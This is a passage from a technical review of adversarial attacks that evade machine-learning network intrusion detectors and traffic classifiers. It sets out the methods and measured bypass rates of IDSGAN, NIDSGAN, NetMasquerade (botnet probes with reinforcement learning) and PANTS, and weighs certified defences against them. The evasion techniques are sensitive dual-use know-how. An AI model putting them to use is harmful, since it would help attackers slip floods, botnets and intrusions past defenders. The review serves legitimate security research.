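Lin and colleagues used NSL-KDD, the dataset from the intrusion test of Usama and colleagues. It is a cleaned version of a dataset from a 1999 competition. Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, call it arguably the most popular dataset in intrusion detection and count 125,973 training records and 22,543 test records. Each record has 41 features in four groups:

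- Nine intrinsic features describe the connection itself, including its protocol, service and duration.
- Thirteen content features describe what happened inside the connection, such as the number of failed logins.
- Nine time-based features summarise connections to the same host or service in the past two seconds.
- Ten host-based features do the same for the past 100 connections.

The dataset sorts attacks into four types. Denial of service overloads a machine, and probing scans a network for weak points. In a remote-to-local attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, and in a user-to-root attack, an ordinary user gains full control of it. For each type, Lin and colleagues labeled some groups of features "functional", meaning that the attack depends on them, and kept them fixed.

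| Attack type | Functional groups | Features fixed | Features free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Intrinsic, time-based | 18 | 23 |
| Probing | Intrinsic, time-based, host-based | 28 | 13 |
| User-to-root, remote-to-local | Intrinsic, content | 22 | 19 |

IDSGAN was not tested on probing attacks. The paper's stated reason is that probing and denial of service are both network-based, so one could stand for the other. But the generator can change only 13 features of a probing record, so probing would probably have been the hardest case.

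### Results against seven detectors

Lin and colleagues trained seven kinds of detector on half the training file and used the other half to train IDSGAN against each. The 2018 version of the paper, one of several, gives the following percentages of attack records detected. In the column headed "more fixed", the generator could change 12 fewer features.

| Detector | Denial of service, original | Altered | Altered, more fixed | Rare types, original | Altered |
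|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.37 | 0.04 | 25.66 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.94 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 6.19 | 0.71 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 82.70 | 1.56 | 48.44 | 4.54 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 79.85 | 1.23 | 34.00 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | 75.13 | 0.38 | 10.49 | 12.66 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | 73.28 | 1.32 | 25.98 | 2.44 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.22 | 0.92 | 70.97 | 5.69 | 0.00 |

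Detection of denial-of-service records fell from 73–85% to below 2% for every detector. Lin and colleagues summarise each result by the evasion increase rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of the detection rate after the attack to the rate before it. For the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, this gives

$$1-\frac{1.56}{82.70}=98.11\%.$$

Despite its name, IDSGAN's "evasion increase rate" measures the proportion by which the attack reduced the detection rate. The share of records that evaded the perceptron rose from 17.30% to 98.44%, an increase of about 81 percentage points.

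The difference matters for user-to-root and remote-to-local attacks, which Lin and colleagues tested together because the dataset contains so few of them. Logistic regression has an evasion increase rate of 100% on these attacks, but it had detected only 0.64% of the records before they were altered. The decision tree, the best of the seven detectors, had detected 12.66%. Lin and colleagues attribute these low rates to the shortage of training examples. Because the detectors already missed most of the unaltered records, these results are little evidence of how well IDSGAN works.

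In a more informative test, Lin and colleagues also fixed seven content features and five host-based ones, chosen at random, which left the generator 11 of the 41 features to change. The perceptron again detected 48.44% of the altered denial-of-service records, and nearest neighbours detected 70.97%, close to its original 77.22%. Nearest neighbours labels a record by the most similar training records, and with 30 features unchanged, most altered records probably still resembled known attacks. Naive Bayes still detected only 0.62%. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on which features the attacker can change, which can't be determined from the dataset alone.

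### No packets behind the records

Lin and colleagues present the study as an academic discussion and acknowledge that they did not work with raw traffic. They produced no packets, so their claim that an altered record still describes a working attack depends entirely on which features they chose to treat as functional.

Some of the permitted changes produce internally inconsistent records. Suppose a flood opens 300 connections to one server within two seconds and completes none of them. The time-based error rate is then 1, and IDSGAN leaves it unchanged. The last 100 connections to the server all belong to the flood, so the host-based error rate must also be 1, but IDSGAN may set it to 0. The host-based rate was one of the 12 features that Lin and colleagues later froze, which may partly explain why detection recovered.

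Many of the free features also summarise other people's connections. A user-to-root attack can take place within a single connection, and its 19 free features all describe recent traffic to the same host or service. The attacker can shift these numbers by opening extra connections but cannot remove other users' connections. The attacker usually cannot edit the numbers directly either, as Ennaji and colleagues cite earlier research showing that attackers rarely have access to a deployed detector's extracted features.

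Zolbayar and colleagues add two objections. First, IDSGAN sets no limit on how far a free feature may change, so the feature can reach values that would break the attack. Second, IDSGAN trains on about 60,000 records from the same source as the detector's training data, which they consider close to a white-box setting.

### NIDSGAN: constraints and less data

Their answer is NIDSGAN, in which the generator outputs a change $\Delta x$ to an attack record instead of a whole new record. Before applying the change, the program multiplies it by a mask, a list of ones and zeros that cancels any change to a protected feature. The mask depends on the attack type and the protocol, so a record whose protocol has no TCP flags cannot gain them. The program then moves any out-of-range value back into the range found in the dataset for that type of attack. If denial-of-service records run from 0.20 to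 0.60 on some feature and the change would bring a record to 0.15, the program sets the value to 0.20.

The generator's loss has three parts:

$$L_G=L_{\text{adversarial}}+0.1\,L_{\text{wgan-gp}}+0.2\,L_{\text{perturbation}}.$$

The first part is large when the target, or the attacker's local copy of it, does not label the record benign. The second comes from a Wasserstein critic with the gradient penalty. The critic compares altered attack records with unaltered ones, so it rewards records for looking like real attack traffic, which IDSGAN's discriminator did not do. The third is $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\|\Delta x\|_2-\varepsilon)]$, which penalises changes larger than a limit $\varepsilon$, typically 0.3.

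Zolbayar and colleagues tested three neural-network detectors on NSL-KDD and on CICIDS-2017, a newer dataset of simulated office traffic. Averaged over the tests, the detectors classified 99% of altered flows as benign when the attacker had full access to the detector's training data, 85% when the attacker had up to 10,000 separate flows, and 70% when the attacker had at most 740. In the last two settings, the attacker sends the flows through the network, records the detector's labels and trains a local model on those labels.

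With so few flows, the local model copies the detector poorly. Zolbayar and colleagues improved it by active learning, in which the attacker sends altered flows that fool the local model, records how the real detector labels them and retrains the local model on the results. With 740 flows from NSL-KDD, this raised success rates from 51–60% to 64–70%, depending on the detector, but it also exposes the attacker more, since it requires sending up to three times as many flows. On CICIDS-2017, which was far easier to attack, 140 flows were enough for success rates of at least 90% without active learning.

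They also compared the two methods on NSL-KDD. Without constraints, both succeeded nearly every time. Under the constraints, IDSGAN's success rate fell to 19%, while NIDSGAN's was 96% with 60,000 training records and 75% with 740. The 75% is higher than any of their active-learning results for that number of flows, and they do not explain why. The comparison may be unfair to IDSGAN, whose generator was not designed to work within these limits, but it shows that most of IDSGAN's successful records had relied on changes that NIDSGAN's constraints rule out.

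NIDSGAN still edits features, not packets. Zolbayar and colleagues name tools that could replay edited traffic but leave those experiments to future work. Their range check also treats each feature separately. A record with a mean packet length of 700 bytes and a maximum of 500 would pass if both numbers were common among attacks of that type, even though a mean cannot exceed the maximum. The ranges also depend on the dataset. An attack type with few recorded examples gets narrow ranges, so botnet traffic, one of the smallest classes in CICIDS-2017, was among the hardest to disguise.

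### Newer detectors

Feature-space tests remain common. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) calls them standard practice but notes that the altered features may not match any real flow. It argues that changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 are small enough for an attacker to make. Whether they are depends on how each feature was scaled, as with the limit of 0.01 that Usama and colleagues set. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) keeps IDSGAN's division into changeable and unchangeable features and trains a GAN against a detector that combines several models by vote.

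Other recent studies use the same kind of test to compare new types of detector. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model. They wrote each flow out as text, with the name and value of every feature, and adjusted 0.82% of the language model's parameters to the task. Their attack blends a malicious record $x$ with the average benign record $\mu$:

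$$x'=(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon\mu.$$

It leaves 6 of the 29 features unchanged, keeps counts as non-negative whole numbers, and uses no information about the detector. Atif and Ali report the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| $\varepsilon$ | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
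| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 |

At $\varepsilon=0.2$, XGBoost detected only 45% of the attacks. Its score then partly recovered, possibly because a decision tree's output changes abruptly when a feature crosses a threshold, and thresholds differ between trees.

The language model's advantage may not hold against a determined attacker. The blending does not take the detector into account, so the test does not show how well RoBERTa would handle changes computed to fool it. Atif and Ali also trained RoBERTa only once. On traffic from another network, it wrongly flagged 78% of benign flows, compared with 27% for XGBoost, and it processes flows about 5,800 times more slowly.

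In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which belong to another new type, the tabular foundation model. These models have already trained on many other tables, and they predict a new record's label from labelled example rows, called the context, without further training. Nassiri and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a surrogate model and compared them with random noise of the same maximum size, a control that the IDSGAN study lacks.

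On CIC-IDS2017, the attack changed TabPFN's answer 38 percentage points more often than noise did when each feature could move by up to 0.2 standard deviations. XGBoost's largest gap was almost the same. For TabICL, the gap was 35 points at a limit of 0.05 standard deviations but less than one point at 0.5, so a high success rate may show only that a model is fragile even to noise. Every feature could change in these tests, so Nassiri and colleagues do not claim that real traffic could produce the altered records.

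An attacker can also tamper with the context. Nassiri and colleagues placed ten rows among 2,000, each carrying an unusual pattern and a false "benign" label. When they added the pattern to malicious records, TabPFN classified 96% of them as benign and TabICL 99.7%, while accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. The pattern set some features ten standard deviations above their average, so a simple check of the context might have caught it. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context did no measurable damage.

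In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) covered more methods, computing eight attacks on one neural network and trying them on 15 detectors. The average share of attacks detected fell from 87% in the first test to 67% in the second. This drop understates the effect, because the second test mixed 230,879 unaltered attack records with 205,224 altered ones. If the detectors still found 87% of the unaltered records, they must have missed about 56% of the altered ones. The paper's main text also gives 56%, but its abstract gives 41%. By the same calculation, about six in ten altered records got past the decision tree, which had detected 97% of attacks in the first test.

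### Recognising altered records

GANs can also help the defender. *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) generates artificial flood records with a Wasserstein GAN and gives some of their features benign values, creating adversarial examples for building a more robust detector. But training with a GAN does not guarantee robustness. In *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier* (2020), Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi used a GAN's discriminator as the detector because it had seen many artificial attacks. Small gradient-based changes still got 96% of malicious records past it, and 41% when the three most influential features stayed fixed.

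Alatawi had more success by training a combination of decision-tree models on examples of the attacks, with "adversarial" as a separate label, which cut average attack success to 3%. However, the training and test examples came from the same eight methods and the same surrogate. Another model identified, with 97% accuracy, which method had altered a record, so each method leaves a recognisable trace. The defence may have learned those traces, and it might miss attacks from a new method that doesn't leave them.

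*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) tests two detectors for an attack that turns packet sequences into images and changes only the bits that encode the time between packets. A model trained on normal traffic tries to reconstruct each image, and the first detector raises an alarm when at least 16% of the reconstruction error falls in the timing bits. The second learns normal timing and flags departures from it. Both achieved F1 scores above 0.99, although the first caught only about a quarter of the altered port and service scans on one smart bulb. The attacker in these tests did not know about either detector, and one who did could alter something other than timing.

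Bunzel and Siwakoti also saved the altered traffic as ordinary packet files and read it back. Many of the computed changes disappeared, because a packet file stores times in whole microseconds and packets must follow one another in order. The intrusion detector's score returned almost to its original, malicious level. The timing detector worked from these saved files, so most of the traffic it caught had already lost much of its ability to evade the intrusion detector.

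## NetMasquerade: evading intrusion detection by altering packets

An attacker who alters the packets directly, and lets the detector compute its features from them, can avoid the losses that Bunzel and Siwakoti found. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with NetMasquerade, an attack they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026 in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*.

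### What the attacker can see

The attacker controls a botnet, a group of infected computers that send malicious traffic to a victim's network. A detector on the link into that network classifies flows by statistics such as packet sizes and delays, without reading the packets' contents. It forwards traffic it labels benign and drops or slows the rest. The attacker does not know the detector's model, features or training data.

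The attacker learns about the detector by sending probes that have the packet sizes and timing of the planned attack but harmless contents. Any reply from the destination shows that the probe got through, and silence suggests that the detector blocked it. This is hard-label feedback, as in IDSGAN, but it comes from packets sent over a network.

### Learning the patterns of benign traffic

The first of NetMasquerade's two stages needs no contact with the target. Liu and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, to fill in hidden packets. For each flow, their model, Traffic-BERT, reads the sequence of packet sizes in parallel with the sequence of delays between packets. Each size is a separate item in the model's vocabulary. Delays range from microseconds to seconds, so the program sorts them into intervals on a logarithmic scale.

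Each sequence has 512 positions, enough for about 99% of flows. The few longer flows carry most of the bytes on the internet, so the program cuts them into overlapping segments instead of discarding their ends.

Like other models of its type, Traffic-BERT relates positions to each other by attention:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The model computes the queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ from its inputs, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For each position, the softmax function turns the similarity between its query and all the keys into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. The queries, keys and values usually come from the same sequence, but Traffic-BERT also has layers in which the queries come from the packet sizes and the keys and values from the delays, or the reverse. This lets it learn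 how sizes and delays are related, for instance that in a download one full-sized packet follows another almost at once.

Liu and colleagues trained the model on more than a million flows recorded on an internet backbone in June 2023. In each training step, the program selected 15% of the positions and hid most of them in both sequences. The model learned to restore the hidden values. Training took about 75 hours.

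### Choosing what to alter

In the second stage, a small neural network is trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to change a malicious flow. For a flow of $n$ packets, it has $2n+1$ choices, since it can change one of $n$ delays or insert a dummy packet at one of $n+1$ places. The destination discards the dummy packets. NetMasquerade does not change the sizes or contents of the attack's own packets.

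Suppose that the network picks the fourth delay. The program hides that value, and Traffic-BERT replaces it with one that would be normal there in benign traffic. The attacker sends the altered flow as a probe and computes the reward

$$r=r_E+\beta r_D+\gamma r_M,\qquad r_E=\frac{e_{t+1}-e_t}{n}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the number of the flow's original packets that got past the detector before the change, $e_{t+1}$ is the number after it, and $n$ is the total number of original packets. When a detector accepts or rejects whole flows, $r_E$ is 1 for the change that gets the flow through.

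The dissimilarity penalty $r_D$ is $-1$ for every change, which encourages the learner to stay close to the original flow. With $\beta=0.05$, a change that gets the whole flow through receives a reward of $0.95$, and one that achieves nothing receives $-0.05$. Training therefore favors one well-placed change over several.

The effectiveness penalty $r_M$ depends on the attack. For a flood, it is the sending rate. Despite its name, this term rewards keeping the flood fast, because $\gamma$ is never negative. For phishing, it can be zero, because the harm comes from the contents, which stay the same.

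The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards randomness in the policy $\pi$:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \eta^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

$H$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices for the flow $s_t$ at step $t$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term, and $\eta$ discounts later rewards. The entropy term keeps the learner trying new positions, which helps because a blocked probe doesn't show how close it came to passing. Two other networks estimate the total future reward from each change. Once training ends, the attacker no longer needs feedback and stops altering a flow when this estimate reaches a threshold. Liu and colleagues set a separate maximum number of changes for each case, never above ten.

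### Results against six detectors

Liu and colleagues replayed 12 kinds of malicious traffic from public datasets: two network scans, two floods, traffic from four botnets (Mirai, Zeus, Storm and Waledac) and four encrypted web attacks, including spam. They trained six detectors and measured attack success as the percentage of malicious flows that a detector missed. As a control, they made the same number of changes at random, altering delays and adding packets.

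| Detector | Basis of its decision | NetMasquerade, average | NetMasquerade, lowest | Random changes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Frequency patterns in a flow | 98.78 | 93.55 | 52.18 |
| FlowLens | Distribution of packet features | 97.17 | 91.02 | 52.93 |
| NetBeacon | Flow features, classified by decision trees | 98.09 | 84.48 | 39.20 |
| Recurrent network | Sequence of sizes and delays | 97.82 | 84.85 | 44.92 |
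| CICFlowMeter with a neural network | More than 80 flow statistics | 96.26 | 74.75 | 50.32 |
| Kitsune | Departure from benign packet statistics | 91.77 | 75.22 | 41.59 |

The paper's headline figure of over 96.65% is the average of the six detectors' averages, so it does not hold for every case. Spam was the hardest traffic to disguise for the last four detectors in the table. One passage gives 99.1% for Kitsune, but the individual results average 91.77%, which also fits the headline figure. The paper reports 80 scenarios, but six detectors and 12 kinds of traffic make 72. The other eight may be the tests against a certified defence.

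Kitsune learns only from benign traffic and flags whatever differs from it. This may explain why it resisted the attack best, since Traffic-BERT had learned what normal traffic looks like from a different network.

The measure of success also counts flows that the detector would have missed without any changes. These can't account for much of the result, because the detectors missed just 11% to 22% of flows on average when Liu and colleagues randomly altered only the delays.

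Amoeba, an earlier attack that also uses reinforcement learning, was the strongest competing attack on most detectors. It splits and pads packets throughout a flow, and the receiving computer has to put them back together. That is feasible for someone evading censorship with the help of a server abroad, but not for an attacker whose target is the receiving computer.

Liu and colleagues tested which parts of NetMasquerade mattered by removing them one at a time, using two detectors and eight kinds of traffic. The complete attack had an average success rate of 98%. When the program chose positions at random and Traffic-BERT filled them in, success fell to 43%. When the learner chose the positions, success was 62% with random values and 72% with the flow's average value. The choice of position therefore mattered most. Average values worked nearly as well as Traffic-BERT for some kinds of traffic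 but much worse for others. On Storm traffic against NetBeacon, success was 24% with averages and 99.7% with Traffic-BERT.

The changes left the bandwidth distributions of the two floods almost the same. Their Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ, were 0.009 and 0.013. NetMasquerade processed about 4,239 packets a second, nearly 70 times as many as the earlier packet-level attack described below. Large floods send millions of packets a second, so this speed would better suit attacks that send packets more slowly.

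### The earlier search for matching packets

Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, had already altered packets without any feedback from the detector. Their attacker collects benign traffic and trains a GAN on it. The generator proposes target features $f^*$ that the discriminator accepts as benign and that lie as close as possible to those of the malicious traffic. No packets need to exist that would produce exactly these features. The program therefore looks for the permitted alteration that comes nearest:

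$$\hat t=\arg\min_{t'\in M(t)}\ \|E(t')-f^*\|.$$

$M(t)$ is the set of permitted changes to the traffic $t$, and $E$ is the attacker's feature extractor. Like NetMasquerade, the attack changes delays and adds dummy packets. It searches using particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate solutions moves step by step towards the best ones found so far.

Han and colleagues tested attackers who knew Kitsune's features and attackers who had to guess them. The table shows the percentage of previously detected malicious traffic that evaded Kitsune.

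| Traffic | Features unknown | Features known |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 83.46 | 99.42 |
| Fuzzing | 82.68 | 98.69 |
| SSDP flood | 53.19 | 78.53 |
| Port scan | 35.56 | 97.66 |
| Password guessing | 49.50 | 71.81 |
| Distributed flood | 33.06 | 55.94 |

Knowing the features mattered most for port scans. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they ran this attack with Kitsune's features against the other five detectors, where it averaged between 27% and 58%. NetMasquerade avoids this problem because it probes the actual detector.

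The older attack also changes the traffic much more. Han and colleagues allowed one extra packet for every two original ones and let the traffic take up to five times as long, which would weaken a flood considerably. But they checked more thoroughly that the altered attacks still worked. They rebuilt each attack and replayed the altered traffic on virtual machines, where the Mirai scan still found all eight open devices. Liu and colleagues measured the floods' bandwidth but did not report whether the targeted servers became unavailable.

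Han and colleagues also tested three defences on Kitsune. Adversarial training helped little, because the attack could still exploit weak features. Removing the 20% of features that the attack could manipulate most easily worked best. This cut the evasion rate by more than 50% in most cases and changed Kitsune's F1 score by no more than five percentage points.

### The conditions NetMasquerade depends on

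NetMasquerade learns from whether its probes are blocked, so it cannot learn from the many intrusion detectors that only examine a copy of the traffic and alert staff. Even when a detector does block traffic, the feedback can be wrong, because a probe may go unanswered for other reasons or the defender may send misleading replies. Liu and colleagues simulated this by giving the learner false feedback. When 5% of the feedback was false, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points. When 30% was false, the success rate fell further and training became less stable, but the attack did not collapse.

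A defender could also block any host that sends suspicious probes. Liu and colleagues reply that in-line detectors usually drop packets instead of banning addresses, because many legitimate users may share one address. They also argue that the attack needs few probes. Against NetBeacon, it reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. Training usually finished within 2,000 probes, whereas IDSGAN might need a million or more queries. They say this volume is too low to trigger scanning alarms in common products.

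This only partly answers the objection. Early in training the detector blocks many probes, and each one has the sizes and timing of a real attack. An analyst might notice several hundred of them even if no automatic alarm went off. Liu and colleagues did not test a defender who blocks senders after repeated detections, and they did not attack a live system.

The paper justifies its assumption that nobody inspects payloads by pointing to encryption, which makes detectors based on packet sizes and timing more attractive. Floods and scans also often have no revealing contents. But only the four web attacks in the paper's tests used encrypted traffic, so a second detector that reads contents might have caught some of the botnets.

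The attacker's and defender's data are also less strictly separated for the botnets than for the other attacks. The botnet datasets contained hardly any benign traffic, so Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on backbone traffic from August 2023, recorded at the same measuring point as the June traffic used for Traffic-BERT. They maintain that the two distributions are unrelated, which seems unlikely for traffic recorded on the same link two months apart. This probably did not inflate the overall result much, because success was similar for most of the attacks that used other benign traffic.

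### Evasion without probes

The timing attack by Ennaji and colleagues does not need the feedback that NetMasquerade relies on. It exploits the detector's fixed time windows, not a record of which connections are open. They call it the Phantom State Attack because the detector ends up with a false picture of the network's state.

In the tests, the detectors computed five features from each two-second window of traffic. The attack had to stay within each flow's normal variation in timing and within a general limit on how far it could shift a packet in time. With that limit set to one second, the attack succeeded for 85% to 96% of the distributed denial-of-service windows that the detectors had previously caught in DataSense, one of the two industrial datasets. On the other dataset, ToN-IoT, its success rate for the same type of traffic was practically zero.

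The DataSense traffic consisted of slow attacks that tie up connections, with their packets spread thinly over many windows. Moving a few packets could leave a window empty, so the detector had no record to classify. Ennaji and colleagues counted these empty windows as successes, although the model had not misclassified anything, and also reported success for the remaining windows separately.

The attack became easier to detect as the timing shifts grew. In a test on backdoor traffic, a monitor that compared expected and observed packet times missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when the limit was one second. An attacker who never probes would not know that larger shifts were being caught more often.

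*DeepRed* (Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who already controls a computer inside the network and wants to keep communicating with it. It uses a GAN to find changes that obey internet protocols and that the attacker can make in actual packets. In its most restricted form, it alters one feature of one packet. DeepRed lowered detection rates by up to 20%, a much smaller effect than NetMasquerade's. The two figures come from different detectors and measures, but DeepRed's result suggests that evasion becomes much harder when an attacker can change very little.

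### What a certificate covers

Liu and colleagues tested NetMasquerade against one certified defence, BARS, which they added to Whisper and to the recurrent network. A robustness certificate guarantees mathematically that no change within stated limits will alter a model's answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, obtain it by randomised smoothing. The detector classifies many copies of a flow's features $x$, each with different random noise $\varepsilon$, and returns the most common label:

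$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big).$$

If one label wins by a wide margin, a small shift in $x$ cannot overturn the result. BARS adjusts the noise to each feature, because a packet count and a delay vary in different ways. In its simplest version, with noise of scale $w_i$ for feature $i$, the guarantee is

$$g(x+\delta)=g(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i/w_i)^2}\le r.$$

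The radius $r$ grows with the winning label's share. For normally distributed noise and a share of at least 95%, it is about 1.64. A feature with $w_i=0.1$ can then move by 0.164 if no other feature changes, and one with $w_i=0.02$ by 0.033. The guarantee covers only the region around one particular flow.

A single edit to the traffic can move the features outside this region. If 20 packets are sent 10 milliseconds apart and the attacker lengthens one gap to a second, the average gap rises from 10 to 62 milliseconds and the longest from 10 to 1,000. NetMasquerade kept a high success rate against BARS on eight datasets. On some, it succeeded more often than without BARS, probably because the added noise made the detector less accurate. The theorem still holds because the altered flows lay outside the certified regions.

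A certificate also guarantees only that a label will stay the same under limited changes to the input, even if the label is wrong. In their tests with Kitsune, Wang and colleagues certified only traffic that the detector accepted as normal, whereas evasion starts with traffic that the detector flags.

A more suitable certificate would cover limited changes to the traffic itself. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies models against combinations of padding, delays and inserted dummy packets. It smooths the detector using random variants of the flow altered in these ways. In tests with six traffic-analysis models and two datasets, its guarantees were much stronger than those of BARS and two other methods, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary traffic.

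NetMasquerade changes packet delays and inserts packets, and CertTA covers both kinds of alteration. A certificate would hold only if the alterations stayed within its limits. For example, if a certificate allows three dummy packets and 50 milliseconds of added delay, and an attacker inserts six packets, the detector may still give the right answer, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

The limits cannot be raised enough to cover every attack. With enough changes, a malicious flow can have exactly the same sizes and delays as a benign one, and a detector that uses only those features must then give both the same label. Stronger noise does not solve this either, because beyond a certain point it blurs the difference between benign and malicious traffic and weakens the guarantees.

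Liu and colleagues propose but do not test three defences: training detectors on altered packets, certifying detectors against up to a maximum number of inserted packets, and varying the model at random so that an attacker cannot learn one fixed boundary. Yan and colleagues combine certification with an anomaly detector, so that the certificate covers small changes and the anomaly detector flags large ones. The combination stopped most altered flows at every attack strength they tried. They tested three attacks, including Amoeba but not NetMasquerade, which makes few changes and models them on benign traffic. One of their anomaly detectors was Kitsune, which on its own had missed 92% of NetMasquerade's flows.

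## Traffic classifiers: PANTS and NetGuise

Unlike an intrusion detector, which determines whether a flow gets through, a traffic classifier determines how the network treats flows, most of which are harmless. Operators can use its labels to set priorities, plan capacity, bill customers and enforce rules such as a company's ban on certain applications.

The harm from an error depends on what the operator does with the label. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) describes an operator that sends games and other real-time applications over a path with short delays but little capacity. A developer can get faster service than competitors by altering the sizes and timing of an app's packets until the classifier labels them as a game. A compromised router could do the same to large amounts of other people's downloads. The path would then fill up, and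 real games and calls would slow down or fail even though their own packets had not been altered.

### Fixed changes for live traffic

Usama and colleagues disguised mail flows in 2019 by editing records of finished connections. Someone who alters a live connection knows and controls less of the traffic. In a chat or a call, the later packets depend on what people say next, and many come from the other side.

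Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili (2020), in *Adversarial Network Traffic*, solved this problem with universal perturbations. They collected traffic of one type, such as calls, and computed a single set of bytes, packet sizes or delays $\xi$ to insert into all of it. In each step, the program inserts the current $\xi$ into a batch of samples, written $x\oplus\xi$, and moves it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss:

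$$\xi\leftarrow\mathrm{Clip}\big(\xi+\epsilon\,\nabla_\xi L(\theta,\,x\oplus\xi,\,y)\big).$$

Clipping restricts the result to values the program allows for real packets. The original bytes are unchanged, so a cooperating receiver can recover them by discarding the insertions. The attacker needs white-box access to a classifier, but no advance knowledge of the connection.

The targets were neural networks that sorted traffic into chat, email, file transfer, streaming, torrents and calls. The table shows recall, the percentage of each class's samples that the classifier labelled correctly.

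| Classifier's input | Insertion | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes of one packet, including port numbers | Padding at the start of the contents, adding 10% | 75–100 in all classes | Below 25 |
| Bytes of the first 10 packets, including port numbers | One dummy packet carrying 500 bytes | 59–95 in all classes | Below 4 |
| Sizes of the first 100 packets | Five dummy packets | 58–94 for chat, email and torrents | Below 12 |

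The last row is weak evidence of the attack's quality, because dummy packets of random size also worked very well for those three classes. Randomly changing the port numbers, which adds no bytes, considerably lowered the single-packet classifier's recall for chat, email and streaming. Inserting more dummy packets did not always work better. In a test on packet timing, recall for streaming fell until the seventh dummy packet and then rose, probably because long runs of packets from the server are typical of streaming.

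In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021), Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr applied the same idea to delays, packet sizes and dummy packets. They call the changes blind because the program computes them without any information about the connection that will carry them. Their search includes remapping functions, which adjust each proposed change so that the result is still valid network traffic.

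Attacks using blind changes to traffic targeted two kinds of surveillance. Website fingerprinting identifies the site behind an encrypted connection, and flow correlation matches traffic entering the anonymity network Tor with traffic leaving it. The blind changes reduced the accuracy of website fingerprinting by 90% while adding 10% to the traffic. When packets were delayed with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the correlation model found 20% of matching flows, down from 90%.

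### How PANTS finds packets to fit the features

Blind perturbations require a gradient that leads all the way back to the packets. Many traffic classifiers compute statistics first, which breaks this chain. PANTS gets past the break by combining a gradient attack with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, or establishes that none exist. Jin and Apostolaki built it for operators, who have white-box access to their own classifiers and want to find the weaknesses before someone else does. It works in four steps:

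1. PANTS computes the features of an original flow, and projected gradient descent proposes new values that would fool the classifier. For random forests, which have no gradient, another method estimates one from small trial changes.
2. PANTS ranks the features by how far the attack moved them, after putting them on a common scale.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked feature, it adds the proposed values one at a time to the solver's conditions. If no packet sequence satisfies them, it drops the latest value and tries the next feature.
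4. It computes the features of every packet sequence that the solver found and checks whether the classifier now gives a wrong label.

The solver may never drop the conditions that describe the attacker's abilities and the rules of the network. Take three packets that arrive after gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds. The attacker can delay the first and third, by $a_1$ and $a_3$, but may add no more than 20% to the total, which is 12 milliseconds. Suppose the gradient attack proposes a longest gap of 45 and a mean gap of 23. The conditions for the longest gap are

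$$a_1,a_3\ge 0,\qquad a_1+a_3\le 12,\qquad \max(10+a_1,\;20,\;30+a_3)=45.$$

They have no solution because the third gap can reach at most 42, so PANTS drops the proposed maximum. The mean requires $a_1+a_3=9$, which is possible. The solver might return $a_3=9$, giving the classifier a flow with gaps of 10, 20 and 39. This flow has the proposed mean and happens to come closer to the proposed maximum.

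Dummy packets are harder because each placement needs a separate run of the solver, and there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to place up to 20 dummy packets in a flow of 100 packets. PANTS therefore cuts the flow into chunks and inserts dummy packets only at the end of each chunk. With this and other shortcuts, it produced about 1.7 samples per second.

### Two attackers, and what the percentages measure

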